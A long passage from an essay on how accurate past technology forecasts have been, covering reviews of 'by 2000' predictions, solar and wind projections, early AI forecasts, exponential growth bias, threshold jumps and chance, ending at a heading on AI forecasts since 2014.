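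Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of no change were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change. If forecasters had mostly gone wrong by denying change, predictions of no change should have done worse. Wise also found at best a weak link between accuracy and general technical knowledge, and none between accuracy and knowledge of the particular field.

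### Forecasts that can fail in only one direction

The wording of a forecast limits how it can fail. A 1967 forecast that a device will exist by 2000 fails only if the device comes after 2000 or never. If the device comes in 1970, the forecast counts as correct, even if its author expected the device in 1999. A forecast that the device will not exist by 2000 can fail only by being too late. Only a forecast of a particular year, or a range of years, can miss in either direction.

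The best-known list of "by 2000" forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named one hundred technical innovations as very likely in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45 forecasts passed, which required an average rating of 2 or better.

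The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and its worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Because every forecast had the same form, the panel could only find failures that were too early or simply wrong, not ones that were too late.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true. Kahn and Wiener gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83%. Everything on the main list should therefore have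 been above 83%, and at least 83 of the hundred should have happened. But Muehlhauser adds that many of the forecasts were vague, and that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends that forecasters could extrapolate, since computers and communication equipment were already rising in performance and falling in cost in 1967.

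Military forecasts show a similar difference. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

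These scores are high partly because the standard was lenient. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. Kott and Perconti chose this standard to judge the technology separately from the politics, since armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity.

They didn't measure how far off the predicted dates were, and they didn't count technologies that no one on their list had predicted. They call the second omission a profound limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can be as serious as expecting one that never comes. Even if three-quarters of a list of forecasts is right, an army that plans around it could still lose to a technology the list leaves out.

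Kott and Perconti also describe a smaller study whose participants predicted in 1981 that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Eighteen forecasts are too few to reveal a bias either way, but the design is better than most because it included both kinds of forecast.

### Reviews that recorded dates

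A second group of reviews examined when each event happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by at most 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts to be off by more years.

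Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later led a larger one for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and natural resources. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. In this sample, forecasts of more than twenty years did as well as forecasts of ten.

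Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. After she removed 12 extreme cases, 423 forecasts remained. Of these, 236 were about events that had happened, on average only about a year sooner than predicted. The average leaves out the other 187 because their events had not happened. Some of those forecasts were about quantities such as national income, where a wrong number needn't mean that anyone expected progress too soon. But others predicted inventions that never arrived, so the average leaves out the largest early errors.

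The sample also has the opposite gap because it includes no forecasts that something would not happen, and such forecasts can fail only by being too late.

The oldest document in the sample shows how much the first gap matters. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, published a long-range forecast made by the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This is meant to keep the most senior or talkative person from swaying the group. Only about one in six of the RAND forecasts that Mullins could check was successful.

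Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample come from this RAND study. Excluding three extreme cases, there were 58 forecasts, all with predicted dates no later than 2000. By the time of the review, 19 of the predicted events had happened, on average six years earlier than the experts had forecast. The other 39 had not, so two-thirds of the forecasts were too early or described things that may never exist. Looking only at the 19 events that happened would make RAND's experts seem too cautious.

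Vague wording also affects these figures. One of the three extreme cases was a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the forecast was recorded as 42 years too late, although the experts must have had something else in mind.

Mullins also reports that every forecasting method beat a random guess, but her test could show only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. By her own calculation, a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, and those that continued a numerical trend 49%. The trend forecasts did much better, but many of them were about urban population, which is probably easier to predict than inventions.

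Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found it hard to learn from. His reasons, given in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), apply to all the reviews described so far. Old forecasts are often imprecise, they seldom come with probabilities, and there is usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. Without that comparison, a success rate is hard to interpret, because 40% would be poor for forecasts of next year's population but excellent for forecasts of inventions that nobody else expected.

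### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. A small research firm, Arb, then searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored them. These are the results for predictions of thirty years or more, leaving out ambiguous cases:

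| Author | All predictions correct | About what technology can do | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) rates the predictions of three science fiction writers as not great but not terrible. It counts a prediction as difficult if it went beyond the existing trend or was unusually detailed. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to read documents and books. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would travel through time.

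Most of the predictions had no date, so the scorers usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, which makes it impossible to measure errors in years. But nearly all the wrong predictions that Karnofsky quotes were too early. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and Asimov thought that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

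Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted ever faster progress since the 1980s, erred in the same direction. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

Luu, a software engineer, chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy: 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil has claimed 86%. Luu checked a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support that figure, so most of the gap comes from how strictly people score the predictions.

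Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to his assumption that growth is exponential or faster almost everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. At that rate, people would on average gain years of life faster than they lived them. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it had been roughly steady or slowing since 1950.

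### Solar and wind power

Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected solar power to grow too slowly. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply every year. In 2009 its main scenario had solar capacity rising from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, or about 12% a year. Capacity instead grew by about 40% a year and passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. By the end of 2025 it was more than 2,000 gigawatts.

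The agency made errors like this for years, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure for annual solar panel installations and projected that they would stay roughly level, but they kept growing exponentially. The agency also underestimated wind power. Its 2000 edition projected little more than 30 gigawatts in 2010, when the actual figure was nearly 200.

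The IEA replies that these scenarios are not forecasts. The main one showed what would happen if governments introduced no new policies, and governments in Germany, China and elsewhere introduced generous ones. That explains part of the gap. But many companies and ministries read the figures as forecasts, and assuming no new policies is likely to understate the growth of a subsidised technology that is already growing fast.

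Forecasts based on experts' own opinions were also too late. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind-power specialists in 2015 and 2020. By the second survey, costs had fallen so much faster than the specialists first predicted that they halved their forecast of costs in 2050.

Jing Meng and colleagues tested whether simple trend models would have done better, in a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took six energy technologies for which experts had earlier estimated future costs, and compared those estimates with the real costs in 2019. They then made forecasts from the same period using only the data available then. One kind of model assumed that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The other used Wright's law, by which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

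cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how fast the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%.

The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual costs much more often. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Solar power shows how a trend model can predict progress too late. World solar capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 710 in 2020, a little over four doublings. If costs fell 20% with each doubling, they should have fallen by about 60% over the decade. Instead, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 85%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

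Some energy forecasts expected progress too soon. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that about a thousand reactors would be running in the United States by 2000, but only about a hundred were. Builders put up reactors one at a time, on sites with their own regulators and opponents, and later US reactors cost more than earlier ones. Factories, by contrast, make solar panels by the million, and each new production line is a chance to make them more cheaply.

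### Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2013

Early AI researchers are the standard example of forecasters who were too optimistic, and much of the criticism is fair. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

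The researchers were even further off about general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

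Some of the most quoted forecasts are less foolish in context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services.

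The most extreme forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The same article claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, and it called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that his view had been closer to a remark by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. However, the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that remark is from 1981.

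In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was too early. The second expected it by 2022, and people still disagree in 2026 about whether any system meets that description. The 42% who said more than 50 years were not too early, even though they answered at the end of a period now remembered for its hype.

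After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might come soon. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Some of them worked, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first large study of AI forecasts in 2012. In a database of predictions going back to 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of the decade in which it was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Forecasts that always put human-level AI about twenty years away are probably not based on evidence about progress, which should have shortened the wait over time.

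The forecasts in such collections are also far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those in one collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If the members of a group shared assumptions, their many wrong forecasts amount to only a few independent errors.

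By the 1990s, some forecasts about narrower tasks were too late rather than too early. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

### Four kinds of question

People disagree about which error is more common largely because they mix different questions. One is whether something is possible at all, and nobody knows how often experts are wrong when they answer "never". Most things they have ruled out, such as perpetual-motion machines, have stayed ruled out and so attract no attention. Kott and Perconti's list includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air vehicles by 2020 and another that a flying gunship would carry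 them. Reviewers would need many more such pairs to tell whether doubters or believers are right more often.

Forecasts of when someone will first demonstrate a device have erred in both directions. The RAND experts predicted dates that were too late for many of the things that did appear and too early for many more that didn't. Kott and Perconti's forecasters did well when a single working system was enough to make a forecast correct, especially in fields related to computing.

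Forecasters have mostly expected the costs of solar and wind power to fall later than they did, but they were far too optimistic about the costs of nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle. A long record of steadily falling costs therefore seems a better guide than expert opinion, though forecasts based on such a record still underestimated the fall in solar panel costs.

Forecasts of wide adoption are often early, because even after a device works, people have to buy it, regulators have to allow it and someone has to make a profit. Driverless cars are a recent example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) found that none of the industry forecasts he had recorded in 2017 had yet come true, and that company executives had postponed several. The head of Daimler said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but by late 2019 the company was publicly taking a "reality check".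 In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, but Tesla did not carry its first robotaxi passengers until June 2025, and then in only a handful of cars.

The industry expected driverless cars too soon, but Brooks, its best-known critic, expected at least one use of them too late. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has offered such rides to anyone in San Francisco since June 2024, so his prediction was wrong unless occasional advice from remote staff disqualifies the service.

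Mobile phones spread much faster than forecasters expected. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that the consultancy McKinsey had told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 mobile phones worldwide by 2000. The consultants had correctly noted that handsets at the time were absurdly heavy, batteries kept running out and calls cost too much. By 1999, mobile phones were gaining 900,000 subscribers every three days.

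## Why do forecasters miss breakthroughs?

Forecasters can know a technology well and still predict its future badly. The consultants who expected 900,000 mobile phones by 2000 had described the phones of the early 1980s accurately. Clarke blamed forecasters' lack of nerve and imagination. Psychologists have shown that people badly underestimate exponential growth. Some forecasters watched the wrong trend, others waited for experts to agree, and some were simply unlucky. Forecasters who try too hard to avoid these mistakes can easily expect a breakthrough too soon.

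### Nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke sorted late forecasts by what the forecaster could have known. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the necessary facts but won't accept the conclusion they point to. Clarke thought such people lacked courage, not intelligence. When Newcomb dismissed the aeroplane, George Cayley, John Stringfellow and Octave Chanute had already published the basic facts of flight. Critics of spaceflight could likewise have read Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth.

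In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the most important fact is still undiscovered. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could work out the distances and motions of the stars but never what they were made of. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own pattern of lines in the spectrum, and they soon identified elements in the Sun. Clarke considered Rutherford's remark about moonshine also a failure of imagination. He thought that even in 1940 almost any scientist would have laughed at the idea of releasing atomic energy by bringing two pieces of metal together, because those who believed in atomic energy pictured elaborate electrical machines.

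The distinction is useful because the two mistakes have different remedies. A forecaster can avoid the first by doing the calculation and believing the answer, but can guard against the second only by assigning some probability to discoveries nobody has made yet.

Real cases don't fit these categories neatly. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum by 1815, so Comte was missing an explanation more than an observation. Rutherford had said what kind of reaction would change his mind. The charge of cowardice is also doubtful. Newcomb left speed out of his comparison, and Campbell assumed a wasteful route to the Moon. Both men followed their arguments to a wrong conclusion, and more courage would not have corrected these errors.

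Clarke argued that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong. He called this Clarke's Law, and in physics he counted anyone over thirty as elderly. His evidence was a set of famous dismissals of things that now exist, which makes doubters look worse than they are because it leaves out the ones who were right. Even if the law is true, forecasters can't use it to predict when something will happen.

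Charles Babbage's work shows that a machine can be possible in principle long before anyone manages to build it. In the 1830s this English mathematician worked out the main principles of a programmable computer, to be built from cogs and gears. The British government spent about £17,000 on his calculating machines, but he had completed only small parts of them when he died in 1871. Clarke blamed inadequate precision engineering and said that Babbage had been born a hundred years too soon. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had advised the government that Babbage's machine was worthless. Nobody completed a general-purpose automatic computer for about another century, so although Airy's advice sounds like a failure of nerve, he was much closer to the truth than someone who reasoned in 1842 that the machine was possible and would therefore arrive soon.

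### Straight-line thinking

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some of them to guess the index five years later. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that in some versions 90% of participants gave less than half the right answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Asking for an estimate for each of the five years in turn didn't help, and neither did showing the figures as a curve.

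Repeating the last increase of 93 every year would give a forecast of 613. Many people were not even that high, according to the formula that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to their answers. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people behave as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here α is a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the growth exponent that the person takes into account. Both are 1 for someone with no bias. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. In the pollution example b is 1, so the index grows by 172% a year. A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 expects growth of 22% a year and forecasts about 400. With a β of 0.04, the forecast is about 180.

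Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the right answer five years later is 3. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students answered correctly. Most of the fall has already happened by the time people see such a series, and their error is limited because the numbers cannot drop below zero. This suggests that a forecaster may judge progress better from the price of a calculation than from the number of calculations a dollar buys, although the two contain the same information.

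More data can make the bias worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers made predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven. People seem to judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, and extra points make the gaps smaller. Similarly, a specialist who reads about every small advance might notice fast growth less easily than someone who looks once every few years, though the experiment did not test specialists.

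Teichman and Zamir cite Hanjo Hamann's 2022 critique of the original study. Hamann pointed out that the five pollution figures don't follow an exact exponential and that pollution need not grow exponentially at all. It was sensible, and not a sign of innumeracy, for a participant to doubt that any pollution index could rise 150-fold in five years.

Later experiments found the same bias without relying on that example. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend patterns of dots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous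 five days. The average answers rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

Trying harder does little to correct the mistake. In one experiment that Teichman and Zamir review, about a third of participants multiplied the yearly growth rate by the number of years. Prizes for accuracy made people take longer but didn't improve their answers. Calculators made no difference in another experiment, and advanced economics students still showed the bias, though less than other students. People are also unaware of the problem. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* greatly overestimated their accuracy, even though they were paid according to their performance.

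Practice with quick feedback works much better. People who made 100 predictions one step ahead, and saw the right answer after each, became very accurate. When people had to predict two steps before seeing any answers, their errors were about ten times as large, though still small. Israelis who had lived through very high inflation also judged its effects better than Canadians did. People who forecast technology twenty years ahead get almost no such practice.

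How much this bias affects real technology forecasts is uncertain. Wagenaar's and Timmers's students had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem, and in the 1977 study they were told to rely on intuition. Analysts at the International Energy Agency had spreadsheets and years of data. They projected level sales of solar panels because they chose that assumption, not because they miscalculated. The experiments may help explain why the assumption looked reasonable to so many readers.

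Exponential growth eventually reaches a limit, and people also misjudge when. In a 1979 experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, participants watched simulated duckweed spread across a square pond on a screen and overestimated how long it would take to cover the surface. People who underestimate growth therefore expect it to reach its limit later than it does. A forecaster who has learned not to assume linear growth can make the opposite mistake and expect exponential growth to continue after it has begun to flatten, as Kurzweil did with life expectancy.

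### Watching the wrong trend

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ocean liner. The speed record, set in 1909, was about 26 knots, and it had been rising by roughly 0.2 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber at 106 knots. The record had risen by 80 knots in ten years, a jump that AI Impacts equates to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

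The speed of aeroplanes had made no such leap. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, which liners reached six years later. Grace points out that even if it could have crossed the ocean, a lead of about six years would have been too small to count as a jump. But its longest flight in 1903 covered 852 feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none had enough range to cross. When one finally did, the record rose by all the speed they had gained over the ships in that time.

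In a threshold crossing, a steadily improving technology reaches the minimum needed for a task and immediately beats the old record by a wide margin. To predict one, a forecaster needs to know what that minimum is, when the technology will reach it, and how it will then compare with the old method.

Range was the quantity to watch for the Atlantic flight. Wilbur Wright flew about 77 miles around a closed course on the last day of 1908, and the French pilot Géo Fourny flew 628 miles in September 1912. Alcock and Brown's route was about 1,890 miles long. A straight line through the two earlier records reaches that distance in early 1921, and an exponential curve reaches it in the summer of 1914. The *Daily Mail* offered a prize for the crossing in 1913, and at least one crew was preparing to try when war broke out in the summer of 1914. By then, racing aeroplanes had exceeded 120 miles an hour,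 so anyone who expected an aeroplane to make the crossing could also have expected it to be much faster than a ship.

The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 was easier to predict in one respect. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so the distance it covers depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance D = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, so

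ground speed = √(gD/2)

A ballistic missile needs a speed of 3.6 kilometres a second, or roughly 7,000 knots, to make the shortest Atlantic crossing, which is about 2,600 kilometres. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record, an airliner of 1945, flew at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s was bound to break the record by a huge margin. The R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

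Someone with the right information could also have predicted the date. The V-2 had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944, and the Soviet R-5 missile reached 1,200 kilometres in 1953. An exponential curve through those two points reaches 2,600 kilometres in 1958, a year after the R-7 flew. Few people outside the Soviet Union could have drawn that curve, because the Soviet government kept the R-5 secret, much as the Allies had hidden their work on the atomic bomb during the war.

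These calculations look better than they should, because each uses only two records and was made after the challenger had won. A forecaster in 1912 had to consider every possible rival to the liner, and one in 1950 might have spent years following the nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew. The method also needs a trend to follow, so it would not have helped with fission, which had no earlier, weaker versions.

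A forecaster can also use the wrong threshold. In 1919, Alcock and Brown's aeroplane had enough range to cross the Atlantic once, and it crashed on landing. Regular passenger service by aeroplane across the North Atlantic did not begin until 1939, and ships carried more passengers on the route than aircraft until the late 1950s, so anyone who thought the 1919 flight meant the end of the ocean liner was almost forty years early.

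### When experts still disagree

Someone who waits for experts to agree that a breakthrough is near may wait until after it has happened. Korzekwa found that specialists often disagreed about which methods would work, and sometimes about quite basic facts, right up to the event:

- The team behind the first Atlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and the cable failed partly as a result.
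- Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely different estimates of the first bomb's power, and some expected it not to work at all.
- Few of the people racing to build a laser expected much from the design that won in 1960.
- Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection.

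Korzekwa argues that scientists settle such questions by experiment, so the first successful device removes doubts that argument could not. He adds that these experts were uncertain but mostly knew which facts they were missing. The teams racing to fly across the Atlantic seem to have had little of importance to argue about.

This is one of four patterns that Korzekwa noticed in the AI Impacts cases. Another is that major advances usually follow smaller ones that few people remember. Before the laser, for example, engineers had built increasingly intense electric lamps, and in the 1940s they produced even brighter flashes by setting off explosives in argon. The other two are that the first version is poor and that it then improves rapidly, as with the Atlantic cables. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph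 for publication.

These patterns suggest that forecasters may be late because they overlook the small advances that come before a breakthrough, or because they see the poor first version and assume that a useful one is still decades away. Korzekwa estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. Computer chips are a clear exception to the last pattern, since they kept improving at much the same rate through large changes in the underlying technology. The first nuclear weapon is an exception to the pattern of poor first versions, because the project's leaders needed a usable bomb from the start.

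Disagreement among experts doesn't show that a breakthrough is close, because experts also disagree about ideas that take another fifty years or never work. Their doubts can also delay an invention. Korzekwa blames scepticism and misunderstanding for much of a ten-year delay in developing penicillin. In that case, a pessimistic forecast would have looked more accurate because pessimists had slowed the work.

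Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. In October 2017 he argued that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists closest to them. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright's gloomy forecast of 1901.

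The title of his essay refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without fear of looking foolish. He expected no event before AGI to serve as such an alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people who refuse to act under uncertainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

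The argument implies that looking distant is only weak evidence of being distant, not that AGI, or anything else that looks distant, is near. Suppose experts see 80% of breakthroughs as remote when they are five years away, and 95% when they are fifty years away. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely, and then learned that experts considered the breakthrough remote, should still give the nearer date a probability of 46%. The 80% and 95% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures. If experts recognised most approaching breakthroughs, their doubts would be much stronger evidence.

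Yudkowsky's historical examples can't settle whether a technology that looks distant is likely to be distant, because he chose them from inventions that did arrive. In MetaFilter's discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had the opposite record, since it had been predicted to be ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Fusion power has looked decades away since the 1950s, and so far that impression has been correct. Someone who gave it no weight would have had to spend seventy years taking seriously the possibility that a fusion power station was imminent.

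Insiders also sometimes get clear signs that a breakthrough is coming. A year after Wilbur Wright's gloomy forecast, results from a new glider gave the brothers good reason to expect success, and they began building a powered machine. They had more than a year's notice, but the public, which couldn't see their measurements, had almost none.

### Chance

Even a perfect forecaster would be late more often than early in some circumstances. Suppose a discovery has a hazard rate of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years. The chance that the discovery comes within n years is

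1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for five years and 64% for twenty. A forecaster who knows the hazard rate exactly and names the average date will therefore usually see the discovery come by then, often long before.

The forecaster is still unbiased in the sense that the errors cancel out over many such discoveries. On average, a discovery that comes within 20 years arrives about 11 years before the forecast date, and one that takes longer arrives 20 years after it. Forecasts are therefore often too late by a fairly small margin, and less often too early by a large one. If the forecaster instead gives the median date, which here is in the fourteenth year, the two errors are about equally frequent.

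Surprises are more common for a forecaster who follows several fields. If twenty unrelated discoveries each have a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens next year is 64%. The forecaster could correctly say that each is twenty years away on average and still be surprised by at least one in most years.

In practice nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. The average wait is 10 years in the first case and 100 in the second, so the overall average is 55 years. Yet the discovery has a 37% chance of coming within ten years and about a 71% chance of coming before the average date. The possibility of a very long wait pushes the average far into the future. If there is any chance that the discovery will never happen, the average wait is infinite.

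This forecaster should also become more pessimistic as time passes. After 20 years without the discovery, the probability that the hazard rate is 10% has fallen from 50% to 13%, and the expected remaining wait has risen from 55 years to 88. If the discovery happens the next year, the forecast will look absurd, although the forecaster used the evidence well. Some of the confident doubt that precedes breakthroughs may be a reasonable response to decades of failure.

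The lopsidedness is much weaker when an invention depends on a long series of steps. Suppose it needs ten, one after another, each taking two years on average with equally unpredictable timing. The average wait is again 20 years, but a very early arrival is almost impossible:

| Years from now | One discovery, 5% chance each year | Ten steps of two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.03% |
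| 10 | 40% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 54% |
| 30 | 79% | 93% |
| 40 | 87% | over 99% |

Chance is a better excuse for some late forecasts than for others. The second Atlantic telegraph cable came eight years after the first, mostly because its promoters struggled to raise support, and Grace suspects that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, brought it forward by years. A forecaster could not have predicted Field's persistence from trends in telegraphy. The Moon landing, by contrast, needed large rockets, satellites, crewed flights and a lander, in roughly that order, so a forecaster could watch the steps being completed. Fission was closer to a single discovery, which someone could have made in any of the four years between the experiments in Rome and those of Hahn and Strassmann.

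## How have forecasts of AI made since 2014 turned out?

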